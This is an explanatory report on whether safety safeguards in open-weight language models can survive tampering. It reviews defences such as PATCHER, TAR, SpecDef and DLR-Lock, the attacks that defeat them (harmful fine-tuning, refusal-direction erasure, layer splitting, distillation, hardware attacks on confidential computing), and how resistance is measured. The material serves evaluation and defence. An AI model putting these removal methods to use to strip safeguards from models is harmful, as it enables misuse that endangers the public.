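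The main test of PATCHER used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and an attack of 2,000 steps, in which a fifth of the examples were harmful and the rest were mathematics problems. After the attack, the shares of answers rated most harmful on three sets of requests were 56.0%, 38.8% and 58.6% with ordinary refusal training, and 18.2%, 18.1% and 26.5% with PATCHER. The advantage persisted when the attack ran for longer on the same examples, but the defence weakened as the number of different examples grew. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the shares were 90.7%, 48.3% and 91.3% with ordinary refusal training, and 56.4%, 26.0% and 55.5% with PATCHER.

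PATCHER's designers also tried adaptive attacks, and some of them worked well. The original attack had drawn harmful answers to about 21% of requests on average. Larger training steps raised this to 64%, compared with 80% for ordinary refusal training. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, raised it to 45%. In another attack, they first trained the model to prefer harmful answers to its own refusals. PATCHER then did about as badly as ordinary refusal training, averaging 42% to 45% in two versions of the attack, compared with 41% to 47%. The designers acknowledge these weaknesses and suggest adding more kinds of attack to the rehearsals.

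Those results come from PATCHER's own designers, who had an incentive to look for settings in which it worked. The older defences have generally done worse when outsiders tested them. In experiments by Rosati and colleagues, the strongest attack made a Llama model with Vaccine as harmful as the undefended one. In the main PATCHER test, Vaccine and Booster mostly did no better than ordinary refusal training, and TAR did much worse. Tests by rivals can also be unfair, since a defence may need careful tuning, and PATCHER's designers had retrained most of the TAR models themselves. Casper and colleagues note that no benchmark has yet thoroughly compared all these types of defence. They report that even the best methods have consistently failed within dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

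### The attacker moves second

A developer has to choose a defence before releasing the weights, while the attacker can study the released model before deciding how long to train it, on which examples and by which method. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that a developer can't rely on training for longer than the attacker, because the attacker can always train for longer still.

The attacker also needs less computation than the developer. PATCHER simulates 300 steps of attack in each of 15 rounds, or 4,500 steps in total. To simulate 3,000-step attacks over the same number of rounds, the developer would have to run 45,000 steps, while the attacker would only have to extend a single run from 300 steps to 3,000. According to earlier advice on testing the security of AI systems, cited by Zloczower and colleagues, few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

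The mathematics behind PATCHER shows the same problem. During a rehearsal, the developer can only estimate which changes to the weights would protect the model against the real attack. When the real attack is at least as long as the rehearsed one, the relative error of that estimate has an approximate upper limit:

error ≤ step size × [A × real steps + B × (real steps − rehearsed steps)]

A and B depend mainly on how sharply the model's errors change as its weights change. A longer rehearsal shrinks the second term in the square brackets but not the first, and the attacker chooses the number of real steps. The formula gives an upper limit on the error but doesn't predict its actual size. In the experiments, lengthening the rehearsal from 50 to 300 steps helped a great deal, and lengthening it further brought smaller gains.

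However, a model can sometimes resist attacks that are longer than the rehearsed ones but of the same kind. Henderson and colleagues rehearsed 16 steps, and their model resisted attacks of up to 1,000. In one of the TAR tests, an attacker trying to recover biology knowledge made no further progress between step 200 and step 1,000, although the rehearsals had lasted only 64 steps. The developer therefore doesn't necessarily have to rehearse as many steps as an attacker will take.

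An attacker may do better by changing the kind of attack than by prolonging it. TAR's rehearsals trained all of the model's weights, but the two attacks its designers could not stop trained only a few. Casper and colleagues suggest that rehearsing a more diverse set of attacks might give broader protection. The developer would still have to choose that set before release, and an attacker who knows which attacks were rehearsed can look for a different one.

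## Whether removal could ever be made impossible

Researchers have found attacks on most of the defences described so far, but that doesn't prove that a better one is impossible. A general argument has to cover safeguards that nobody has invented yet. One such argument has four premises:

1. Someone with full access can run any calculation on the weights and change them in any way.
2. The developer has withheld nothing that the model needs in order to run.
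3. A model can learn the blocked behaviour from examples.
4. The person has enough examples and enough computing power.

If all four are true, the person can train the released model to do what the developer tried to prevent. If that fails, they can use the examples to train a new model. No safeguard in the weights would then be permanent.

### How far the premises hold

Full access includes the freedom to run any calculation, which covers much more than training. Rosati and colleagues (October 2026) describe a version of the two-weight toy model in which a and b are both 0. Gradient descent can never improve it, because each weight changes in proportion to the other, so both stay at 0. A developer who tested only training would conclude that nobody could teach this model anything. But anyone with full access can set b to 1 by hand, and then a single training step of the right size is enough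 to teach it.

Time still limits what anyone can calculate. A thief with a complete encrypted file could in principle try every possible key, but the search would take far too long, and cryptography relies on this.

A developer can protect a model by encrypting the weights and keeping the key inside a chip, or by keeping part of the model on its own server. Both methods withhold full access from the user, and anyone who gets past them has that access.

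The holder can find suitable examples more easily for some behaviours than for others. A few harmful examples are enough to make a model willing to answer, and erasing a refusal direction doesn't require any harmful answers. Knowledge that the model never acquired is harder to supply. To retrain filtered models like those of O'Brien and colleagues, the holder has to find text containing the missing facts, and some facts are secret or unpublished. More computing power won't supply an unpublished laboratory result, although a capable model might infer part of it. The premises about examples therefore hold for refusals and for subjects with plenty of public material, like hacking, but are doubtful for rare technical knowledge.

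An attacker never needs to spend more on removing safety constraints than it would cost to train a comparable model from scratch. Apple researchers Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* that an attacker can also train a new model to imitate the protected one's answers, a method called distillation. They estimate that both options cost roughly the same, and conclude that no defence can withstand an attacker who can afford either. Distillation is hard to prevent because it needs only the model's outputs, and a model that answers harmless questions well produces good training data for an imitator.

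### Possible, cheap, and impossible to rule out

The argument supports only the weak claim that removal is always possible if suitable examples exist. Someone with enough data and computers can train a useful model even from random weights. Henderson and colleagues wanted their self-destructing models to be no better a starting point for an attacker than random weights, and the argument doesn't rule out building such models.

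A stronger claim is that removal always takes few resources. The premises don't specify how many examples or how much computing power would be enough, so this claim has to rest on experiments. The evidence is strong for refusal training, since Arditi and colleagues removed refusals from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $5. It is weaker for missing knowledge. What counts as few resources also depends on the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, but describes highly motivated attackers as a concern.

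It is a different matter again to claim that nobody can prove a minimum cost of removal. To show that removal costs at most $5, a researcher needs one successful attack. To show that it costs at least $1 million, the researcher has to rule out every cheaper attack, including those that nobody has thought of. Sakamoto and colleagues define the cost in a way that makes this difficulty explicit:

cost of removal = cost of the cheapest attack that reaches the target performance

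The cost of an attack includes any failed attempts along the way, such as trying out different step sizes.

Researchers can prove that removing safety constraints takes a minimum amount of effort if they specify the type of attack in advance. Sakamoto and colleagues do this for an attacker who fine-tunes their protected model in the simplest way, but their proof doesn't apply to an attacker who uses a standard memory-saving method. A general guarantee would have to limit the progress of every attack it covers, from start to finish. Rosati and colleagues show in their October paper that a lack of information in the model isn't enough by itself to set such a limit.

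These results don't rule out a proof that removing safety constraints takes some minimum amount of effort, at least for some forms in which a developer might distribute a model. Nobody has found such a proof yet, but cryptographers do prove that other tasks are infeasible, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard.

### A defence that makes training diverge

The most precise results on this question come from the February 2026 paper by Rosati and colleagues. Their defence, SpecDef (short for "spectral deformation"), works against accidents but not against skilled attackers.

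Each layer of a model multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of weights, called a matrix. The multiplication stretches the list by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are the matrix's singular values. SpecDef picks a few layers and multiplies their largest singular values by a huge number, such as a million. After each of these layers it inserts an extra one that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. If W is the original matrix, then:

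W = (U S R⁻¹ Uᵀ) × (U R Vᵀ)

S contains the original singular values and R contains the enlarged ones, while U and V only rotate the list. The right bracket is the enlarged layer, and the left bracket is the extra layer. R and R⁻¹ cancel, so the two layers together produce the same output as W.

Training changes the two layers separately, so they no longer cancel out. A small change to the extra layer acts on numbers up to a million times larger than before, so the model's errors change much more sharply. With steps of normal size, the weights overshoot by more each time and training diverges. Tiny steps would be stable, but Rosati and colleagues note that many language models don't learn at all with step sizes below about one millionth.

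In most tests, they enlarged the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers. They counted a run as divergent when perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, doubled. With the Llama model that had undergone unlearning, every attempt to restore the biology knowledge diverged at multipliers of 2,500 or more. When they instead trained a Llama model on harmful answers, only the largest multiplier they tried, a million, made every run diverge.

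Even a multiplier of a billion changed the model's scores on general tests by no more than one percentage point. SpecDef also worked on Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Another method had reduced the number of test images containing nudity from 205 to 32, but fine-tuning raised it to about 119. With SpecDef, the model generated no such images after the same fine-tuning.

A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, because it makes the model learn faster as long as the steps remain stable. On a 20-billion-weight OpenAI model, a multiplier of 1,000 did not prevent harmful training, while 10,000 made every run diverge. Rosati and colleagues also tried three training methods that take sharpness into account. The most successful, Muon, still diverged at multipliers of 100,000.

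### How an informed attacker restores training

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who recognises SpecDef can multiply each enlarged layer by the extra layer next to it, which gives back the original matrix. A developer could try to disguise these pairs of layers, but a theorem in the same paper shows that attackers wouldn't need to find them.

Let M be the largest singular value in any layer. The attacker splits every layer into k layers that share the stretching equally, which leaves the model's answers unchanged:

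largest singular value afterwards = M^(1/k)

The model then has about k times as many layers. If M is 1,000,000, the largest value falls to 100 with k = 3, because 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000, and to 10 with k = 6. The developer gains little by choosing a larger M. Squaring M to a trillion only doubles the k the attacker needs to reach 10, from 6 to 12.

Rosati and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-weight Llama model with one defended layer and a multiplier of a million. Adding one layer didn't help, but after adding two (k = 3), the biology score returned to 60% in about 100 training steps. With a multiplier of a billion, adding three layers was enough.

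Defending every layer of a small model with 360 million weights made the attack require more resources, because moderate stretching in many layers adds up. The attacker had to make the defended model about four times as large for a multiplier of 100,000, six times as large for a million and ten times as large for 10 million.

The theorem applies to defences that slow training by making the model's errors change more sharply. It guarantees smaller singular values, but the evidence that training then works again comes from a few small experiments. Rosati and colleagues prove that only the weight matrices can increase this sharpness without limit. The proof assumes that the inputs have a maximum size and that the other parts of the model can't magnify differences by more than a fixed amount. The result extends to the kinds of layers that language models use, under some further technical assumptions.

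Rosati and colleagues use less formal arguments to reject two other ways of slowing training. A developer could look for weights at which training gets stuck, but these are rare and hard to find, and adding random noise can get training moving again. Or the developer could move the weights far from any harmful version of the model, but pretrained weights are usually already close to one. They conclude that their attack works on any defence that tries to maximise training time, a broader claim than their theorems establish.

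The theorem doesn't cover defences that make each training step require more memory or computation. Sakamoto and colleagues' method, DLR-Lock, replaces blocks of the model with stacks of about 140 to 150 thin layers that produce nearly the same output. Training the model then requires storing or recalculating each layer's intermediate results, which a user who only runs the model can discard.

Researchers fine-tuned a protected and an unprotected Qwen model, each with 600 million weights, on encyclopedia text. The protected model never matched the unprotected model's best result. To reach its own best result, it needed at least 4.8 times as many tokens as the unprotected model needed to reach the same level. Each token also took a third more computation, so the protected model needed at least 6.4 times as much computation in total.

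The measurement covers ordinary fine-tuning at four step sizes, so it doesn't prove a minimum for every attack. An attacker can also convert the thin layers back into ordinary ones, using roughly the same computing resources the developer used to create them, and share the result. Erasing a refusal direction requires no training, so DLR-Lock should do little to prevent it. The method also increases the computing resources needed for harmless fine-tuning, and it lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test from 40.3% to 36.8%.

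### Secure hardware

Rosati and colleagues recommend exploring traditional security methods, including hardware checks and encryption, because their theorem shows that slowing down training cannot guarantee protection. Confidential computing, which keeps data in a protected area of a processor, would let a developer hand over a model without making its weights readable.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the hardware in recent Nvidia systems protects the weights in the main processor, in the graphics chips and on the connections between them. The graphics chip releases the keys for a session only after a check called attestation, in which the hardware provides signed evidence of its state and loaded software. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026)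 reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration of the standard used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

Someone who receives a model in this form can run it but can't read or change the weights, so they don't fully hold it. How long that lasts depends on the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, explains that the design assumes whoever physically hosts the machine won't attack the chips. This is reasonable if the host is a large cloud company. But if a developer distributes a model for people to run on their own machines, every user is a host and might attack the chips.

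In October 2025 researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed a physical attack of this kind, TEE.fail, in which an attacker places a device between a computer's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker can extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including the keys that sign attestation evidence, and use them to run AI workloads outside Nvidia's protection. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, says the attack takes about 15 minutes, that Intel and AMD both consider such attacks outside the scope of their designs, and that AMD plans no updates to prevent them. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a later attack, in which someone who controls the server uses a similar device to feed old encrypted data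 back to the processor.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how software alone can extract the secret from which AMD's first SEV-SNP processors derive their attestation keys.

Attestation also shows what software a machine is running but not where the machine is. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can exploit this by redirecting a connection, so that a user checks a genuine server but sends data to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). A developer who sends a decryption key after such a check might send it to the wrong machine.

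Many personal devices have too little protected memory for a whole language model. Some designs therefore do only the light calculations in protected memory, then disguise the weights and leave the rest to an ordinary graphics chip. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that the disguises in several published designs share a weakness. These disguises reorder and rescale the columns of each matrix and add simple patterns to them, but much of the original structure survives. An attacker can compare the disguised weights with the public model that the developer started from, then use a small amount of data to train a copy that works almost as well as the original. Zhou and colleagues designed a better disguise that defeated their attack, but they didn't try to adapt the attack to it, and they don't claim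 that it is secure against every attack.

### Encrypted and obfuscated models

Cryptography could protect a model on hardware that the attacker controls. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) studies models that anyone can download but that work properly only if the owner approves each input. An attacker can defeat the obvious design, a program that checks for approval and then runs the model, by deleting the check.

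The owner would have to scramble the program so thoroughly that nobody could separate the check from the model. Cheng and colleagues prove that this is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation can be applied to such models. This technique scrambles programs so that, if two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody can feasibly tell their scrambled versions apart.

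A developer might be able to build refusals into a scrambled program in the same way. That would be the closest thing to an exception to the impossibility argument, because the attacker could run the model but couldn't feasibly extract a version without refusals. It still wouldn't protect readable weights, because it would work by hiding the weights from the attacker.

The answers would still reveal information about the model. Cheng and colleagues prove that no such scheme is perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited approved questions, who could reconstruct the model from its answers. They recommend that owners limit the number of answers, but a developer couldn't do that with a program that runs without approval.

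Some researchers expect a full solution to take years of work. Developers can already use ordinary software obfuscation, which makes code hard to follow while barely slowing it down. But this obfuscation has no proof of security, and a skilled person can reverse it.

Another option is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The user could run an encrypted model, but only the owner could decrypt the answers. The method is provably secure under standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. However, Cheng and colleagues report that the calculations often take 1,000 to 100,000 times as long, which makes the method infeasible for large language models. A one-second answer would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. The user would also depend on the owner for every answer, as with an online service, and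 so would never fully hold the model.

### Models with a missing part

A developer can also release a model but withhold a part it needs to work. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *NNSplitter*, changed 275 of the more than 11 million weights in an image-recognition model, which cut its accuracy on a ten-category test to 10%, no better than guessing. Authorised users get the correct values through secure hardware. *Structured access* (2022) describes earlier methods that train a model to perform well only when the user supplies a secret key.

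Unauthorised people can't use the model without the missing part, and in the designers' tests of NNSplitter, fine-tuning did not repair the model. But an authorised user who extracts the correct values from the hardware has a complete model and can retrain it like any other.

A developer could withhold only the dangerous capabilities, rather than something the whole model needs. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes recent work that puts selected capabilities into separate modules during pretraining, which the developer can then leave out of the release. Researchers have so far demonstrated this only at small scale.

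An attacker can hold all of the released model, which runs without a key or a special chip, and still lack the dangerous capability. The attacker would have to train the missing capability into the model, as with a model trained on filtered data.

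## How tamper resistance is measured

Nobody has proved a lower bound on the effort needed to remove a safeguard, so the evidence that a model resists tampering comes from attacking it. The result depends on which attacks the testers try, how harmful the model must become for an attack to count as a success, and how much ability the model may lose in the process.

Once the testers have settled these points, they can define tamper resistance as the least effort with which any of the attacks succeeds. One way to count effort is in updates, the small changes that training makes to the weights:

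updates needed by an attack = smallest n at which harmfulness ≥ h and ability ≥ (1 − d) × ability before the attack

tamper resistance = smallest number of updates needed by any attack in the set

n is the number of updates so far, h is the threshold for harmfulness, and d is the share of its ability the model may lose. With d = 0.1, a model that answered 60% of questions correctly before the attack must still answer at least 54% correctly.

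### Three attacks, three answers

Suppose a developer tests this model with three attacks and sets the threshold at a StrongREJECT score of 0.5. The numbers are invented.

| Attack | Updates until StrongREJECT reaches 0.5 | Ability at that point | Updates until the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training all the weights in small steps | 2,000 | 58% | 2,000 |
| Training all the weights in large steps | 40 | 31% | 900 |
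| Training only a few of the weights | 130 | 57% | 130 |

Training with large steps makes the model harmful after 40 updates but badly damages its other abilities. The attacker mixes ordinary examples into the training, and those abilities recover to 54% by update 900.

The model's resistance is 130 updates, the lowest of the three results, because an attacker is free to train only a few of the weights. The average is 1,010, but the developer could raise it by adding weak attacks to the test, which would leave the minimum at 130. The average gives some idea of how long an attacker might search before finding an attack that works, although only one person has to do that search if they publish the altered model.

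The measured figure is the fewest training updates that any tested attack needs to remove the safety constraints. If the fastest attack a developer tests needs 900 updates, the result is 900, even if an untested attack that trains only a few weights would need fewer. Trying more attacks can lower the figure but never raise it, so the model's real resistance may be lower than any test has found. If no attack succeeds within 5,000 updates, the developer can report only that the attacks it tried need more than 5,000.

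Averaging results across attacks can mislead, as it did in the original results for TAR, the defence that rehearses attacks during training. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that TAR was the first method to withstand the tests they considered, but their main results averaged 28 attacks, two of which had succeeded. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that 20 of the 28 used the same attack on the same text with different settings. The average therefore mostly reflected one kind of attack that TAR could usually stop. Under the definition above, the two successful attacks determine TAR's resistance.

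Many tests instead fix the attacker's effort and measure how harmful the model becomes. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* defines the defender's aim as making harmful answers as rare as possible after the attack, while keeping the released model's score on ordinary tasks above a set minimum. Such tests are easier to run, but they don't show what an attacker could achieve with a little more effort.

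### TamperBench

In *TamperBench* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of one Llama 3 chat model to which other researchers had added defences. The rest were ordinary models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

Two of the nine attacks represented accidental tampering and trained the model on harmless text. Six trained it on harmful answers, in some cases after translating the examples into French or adding jailbreak wording to them. The remaining attack adjusted the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

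For each pairing of a model and a training attack, a program ran 40 trials with different settings, using earlier results to choose later settings. Hossain and colleagues discarded every trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with ten choices per question. The limit is relative, so a model that starts at 45% may fall to 40.5%. From the remaining trials, they kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score. They did not search for the best settings of the attack on the prompt's representation, because each run took seven to eight times as much computation. That attack's fairly mild effect on the larger models is therefore weak evidence that those models resist it.

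Without the limit on how much ability the model could lose, the search would have favoured attacks that ruin the model. When Hossain and colleagues chose trials by harmfulness alone, one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under at least one attack within the limit. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. The most damaging attack was usually one that added jailbreak wording. Such attacks averaged 0.84 across the models, while plain training on harmful answers averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it changed only a few.

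TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama model. But the TAR model was much less capable even before it was attacked. It scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 0.10 and the undefended model scored about 0.45. Part of the gap arose because 22% of the TAR model's responses lacked the answer letter that the grading program looked for. When a language model graded the answers instead, the TAR model's score rose to only 0.24.

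After the malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. However, Hossain and colleagues measured the permitted loss of ability from each model's own starting point, so a successful attack on the TAR model could leave a model that scored 0.16 on MMLU-Pro. A model that weak is likely to give vaguer harmful answers, so the reduction of 0.12 may come partly from lasting refusals and partly from lost ability.

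### What success against a weak attack shows

Several defences were designed to resist a weaker attacker, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a weakened attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. They searched for the defence settings that best withstood it, then for the most effective version of the weakened attack against the newly defended model. On one Qwen model, a tuned version of Booster, a defence that simulates a single harmful step, cut the StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07.

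This is good evidence that a well-tuned defence can protect some models against brief training on mostly harmless examples. That would help a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers, because the company can limit the training time and screen the examples. But someone who holds the weights can train longer and use only harmful examples. When Hossain and colleagues ran the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of the two defences they had tuned. The benefit also varied between models. On a Llama model, tuning Booster against the weakened attack lowered the score only from 0.56 to 0.41.

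The choice of grader can also change whether a defence appears to work. CRL trains a model to represent different harmful requests in similar ways, so that it can't answer them in detail. Across the malicious attacks, the CRL model and the undefended model both averaged 0.85 with the main grader. With a second grader, the CRL model averaged 0.70 and the undefended model 0.76, so the defence seemed to help a little. An earlier abstract of *TamperBench* called CRL, under the name Triplet, a leading defence. The full version drops that claim and concludes that current defences largely fail.

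### Repeating the tests of two defences

Qi and colleagues repeated the experiments that had supported TAR and representation noising, which pushes a model's activity on harmful text towards random noise. They attacked the models the defences' designers had published. In the first experiments, they also kept the designers' code and settings and changed only the order of the training examples.

Training on the same examples in a different order produces slightly different weights, so an attack may succeed with one order and fail with another. The code for representation noising always used the same order. TAR's code was supposed to shuffle the examples, but Qi and colleagues found that another piece of software could cancel the shuffling.

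They ran each attack five times. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three repeated attacks on TAR failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack's best run scored above 60%, close to the original Llama model's score. With representation noising, the worst of the five results was almost as bad as for the undefended model at two of the three step sizes tested.

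The published results fell within the range of the new ones, so the designers had reported them correctly, but some of their attacks had gone badly by chance. An attacker can run an attack five times and keep the best model, so a defence that survives only four of the five runs has failed, unless the attacker lacks the resources for five runs.

The training software also affected the results. When Qi and colleagues replaced the designers' training programs with a widely used one, the attacks generally became more reliable, and the model defended with representation noising became as harmful as the undefended one. The original program for that defence had mistakenly trained the attacked model to predict the question and some blank filler as well as the harmful answer, which probably weakened the attack. Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the questions in the harmfulness test had appeared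 in the material used to build and attack the defence.

TAR's protection seems to have depended on an unstable start to the attack. The attacked model's error jumped during the first few steps, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the large weight changes that followed broke the model. When they began with smaller updates, the jump largely disappeared and the attack reliably restored most of the biology score.

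The biology test could also give misleading results. An early version of the TAR model scored about as well as random guessing when the test compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and graded its full replies, it scored above 45% with the same weights. A later version no longer had this weakness but was too cautious about harmless biology questions.

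Training on harmless material also undid much of both defences. After training on 100 harmless examples, the model with representation noising again answered many harmful questions. The TAR model recovered most of its biology score after training on text its designers had wanted it to remember. This text left out the weapons-related material, so TAR had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

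TAR also protected refusals poorly in the main PATCHER test. Attackers got harmful answers to 91.2% of one set of requests after TAR training, compared with 56.0% after ordinary refusal training.

Outsiders sometimes test a poor copy of a defence. Hossain and colleagues mention a version of TAR in another group's software that simulates only one step of each attack, whereas the original simulates 64. That version's failure would be only weak evidence about the original. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking the models TAR's designers released.

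### Scoring the whole course of an attack

Many tests measure a model only before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) object in *TamperTest* that this hides how long the model resisted. They consider a model that stays safe for 400 steps much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally dangerous.

Their method tests the model before the attack and after every 100 steps, up to step 500. At each point they calculate:

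score = safety × ability

Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong, and ability is its average score on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under the curve of this score over the attack. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they amount to the average score during the attack.

For example, suppose two models start with a score of 0.4 and end with 0.1. If one drops at step 400 and the other at step 50, their averages over 500 steps are:

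(400 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.1) / 500 = 0.34

(50 × 0.4 + 450 × 0.1) / 500 = 0.13

The measure gives a higher score to the model that takes longer to become dangerous. But both models are equally dangerous after an attacker has trained them for all 500 steps, so the difference matters only if some attackers would stop early.

Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked 11 models. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence against tampering, scored highest, at 0.358. They suggest that its carefully selected training data may explain this. A Llama model with a defence called latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training, scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for a slightly newer Llama model without the defence. That gap of 0.005 is too small to show that the defence helped. Changing only the number of examples per training step moved the undefended model's score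 by 0.022, and the general tests and the biology test had only 100 questions each.

The TAR model came last, with a score that the paper gives as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another. Averaged over the attack, its safety was 0.917 and its ability only 0.144. That safety score means it answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It probably often gave no valid answer, which fits the problem that Hossain and colleagues found with its answer letters. A broken model can therefore look very safe on WMDP-Bio, but multiplying safety by ability prevents it from getting a high overall score.

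That multiplication creates a different problem when an attack destroys a model's abilities. The attacker has then failed, which is what defences like SEAM aim for, but the tamper resistance integral still falls because it penalises lost ability whether the defence or the attack caused it. Dahlgren and Muhamed also average the results of four attacks, so a high score can hide one attack that works well. Their measure is a useful summary of how a model changes during training, but it doesn't measure the minimum effort needed for a successful attack.

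### What a credible test needs

A tester has to study the defence and design attacks to suit it, as Qi and colleagues did when they found out how TAR disrupted training. Some of the attacks should involve no training, since Kuo and colleagues used such attacks to get harmful answers from models with TAR and SEAM. Nobody can try every possible change to a model's weights, so Qi and colleagues advise developers to limit their claims to the attacks they have tested thoroughly. A developer could claim, for example, only that refusals survive harmless fine-tuning. Certifiers similarly rate safes against particular tools for a set time.

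The tester also has to keep raising the attacker's budget. Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule from earlier research on attacks against AI systems, which is to plot the attack's success against the number of steps and check that doubling the steps doesn't increase it. For their own 72 extended runs, they plotted ability alongside harmfulness to show how the two changed together.

Even a curve like that can't show exactly how few updates an attacker needs. Zloczower and colleagues planned each run for its full length, starting with tiny steps that grew over the first tenth of training. An attacker who planned a short run could have used larger steps sooner. Finding the smallest number of updates therefore requires running a separate attack planned for each length.

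The budget also includes training examples. When Hossain and colleagues increased the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000, the StrongREJECT score under the best attacks on one Llama model rose from around 0.63 to around 0.7.

Running the same attack on an undefended copy of the model shows how much of the resistance comes from the defence. The models compared must be similar in ability, because weak models can look resistant. After the malicious attacks in the TamperBench experiments, the smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.76 on StrongREJECT, while the Qwen base model with 8 billion weights averaged 0.84. They refused at similar rates (12% and 10%). The small model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were less specific and convincing.

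Testers should measure ability in the original model, in the defended model and again after the attack. A drop from the original to the defended model affects everyone who uses the released model, while a drop during the attack affects only the attacker. A single ability test is often a reasonable guide. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10% in the TamperBench experiments, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases. Several tests are still safer, because a defence may damage one skill more than others.

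People who did not design the defence should attack the released model several times and report the attacker's best result. Designers have an incentive to stop testing once their defence appears to work. Others found the mistakes in the tests of TAR and representation noising because the designers had published the models and code needed to repeat the work.

### What current tests leave out

Most of the models in these tests are far smaller than the leading open-weight models, but Hossain and colleagues ran a few preliminary attacks on larger ones. A Llama model with 70 billion weights reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version, and a Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 0.86, compared with 0.81. These results don't suggest that size alone makes refusals harder to remove, but they cover only two large models and one or two kinds of attack,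 and neither model had a special defence.

The tests also measure danger indirectly, using harmless substitutes such as the quiz questions in WMDP-Bio. StrongREJECT scores come from a language model that doesn't test whether the instructions in an answer work, so a wrong answer can get a high score if it is detailed and confident. TamperBench focuses on refusals, so its results don't show how well models trained on filtered data resist learning the material that was filtered out.

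A model that answers a harmful question doesn't necessarily enable someone to cause harm. Someone making a biological weapon would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and would have to notice and correct mistakes over weeks or months. A rise in StrongREJECT score from 0.1 to 0.8 shows that a model now answers questions it used to refuse, but not how many more people could complete such a project or how much of the help they could have found elsewhere. The harmfulness threshold in the definition of tamper resistance has the same problem, since nobody knows which score corresponds to a real increase in danger.

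Hacking is easier to test directly, because researchers can let a model attack a test system and check whether it breaks in. For instance, Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 on known browser flaws and could count the attacks that worked.

Before releasing weights, developers could run such tests on versions of their models without safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found little public evidence that they were doing this thoroughly, and noted that Meta's evaluations of its Llama models generally gave no figures for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has since published a worst-case test of its open-weight models.

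## Counting the attacker's effort

Researchers usually report tamper resistance in training steps, but the amount of text in a step varies. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology, each of the 10,000 steps covered about 30,000 tokens. In the experiment with rescaled weights, Rosati and colleagues trained on four multiple-choice questions per step. If a question with its answers is about 100 tokens long, each step of the first attack used about 75 times as much text as a step of the second.

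A training step takes more computing power on a larger model. Erasing a refusal direction takes no training steps, so it counts as no effort if effort is measured in steps, although someone has to know how to do it.

Attackers give up because they lack money, skill, time or suitable data, or because they fear getting caught, not because an attack has too many steps. A criminal group can pay for computers and a specialist but may not find the right training text, while an engineer at the model's developer mainly has to worry about colleagues noticing. Engineers and regulators in other fields have found ways to quantify such obstacles.

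### Minutes and tools

A safe has to hold out until someone notices the burglar, so certifiers rate it by how long it withstands particular tools. In the American system, a TL-15 safe resists tools for 15 minutes of "net working time", according to the dealer Safe & Vault Store. Standards.ie's summary of the standard lists classes up to TXTL-60X6, for safes whose door and body resist tools, torches and explosives. Home gun safes have lower ratings. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft device testing and certification* describes a first level in which one technician attacks the safe with common hand tools for five minutes, and a second in which two technicians have ten minutes and stronger tools, such as carbide drills.

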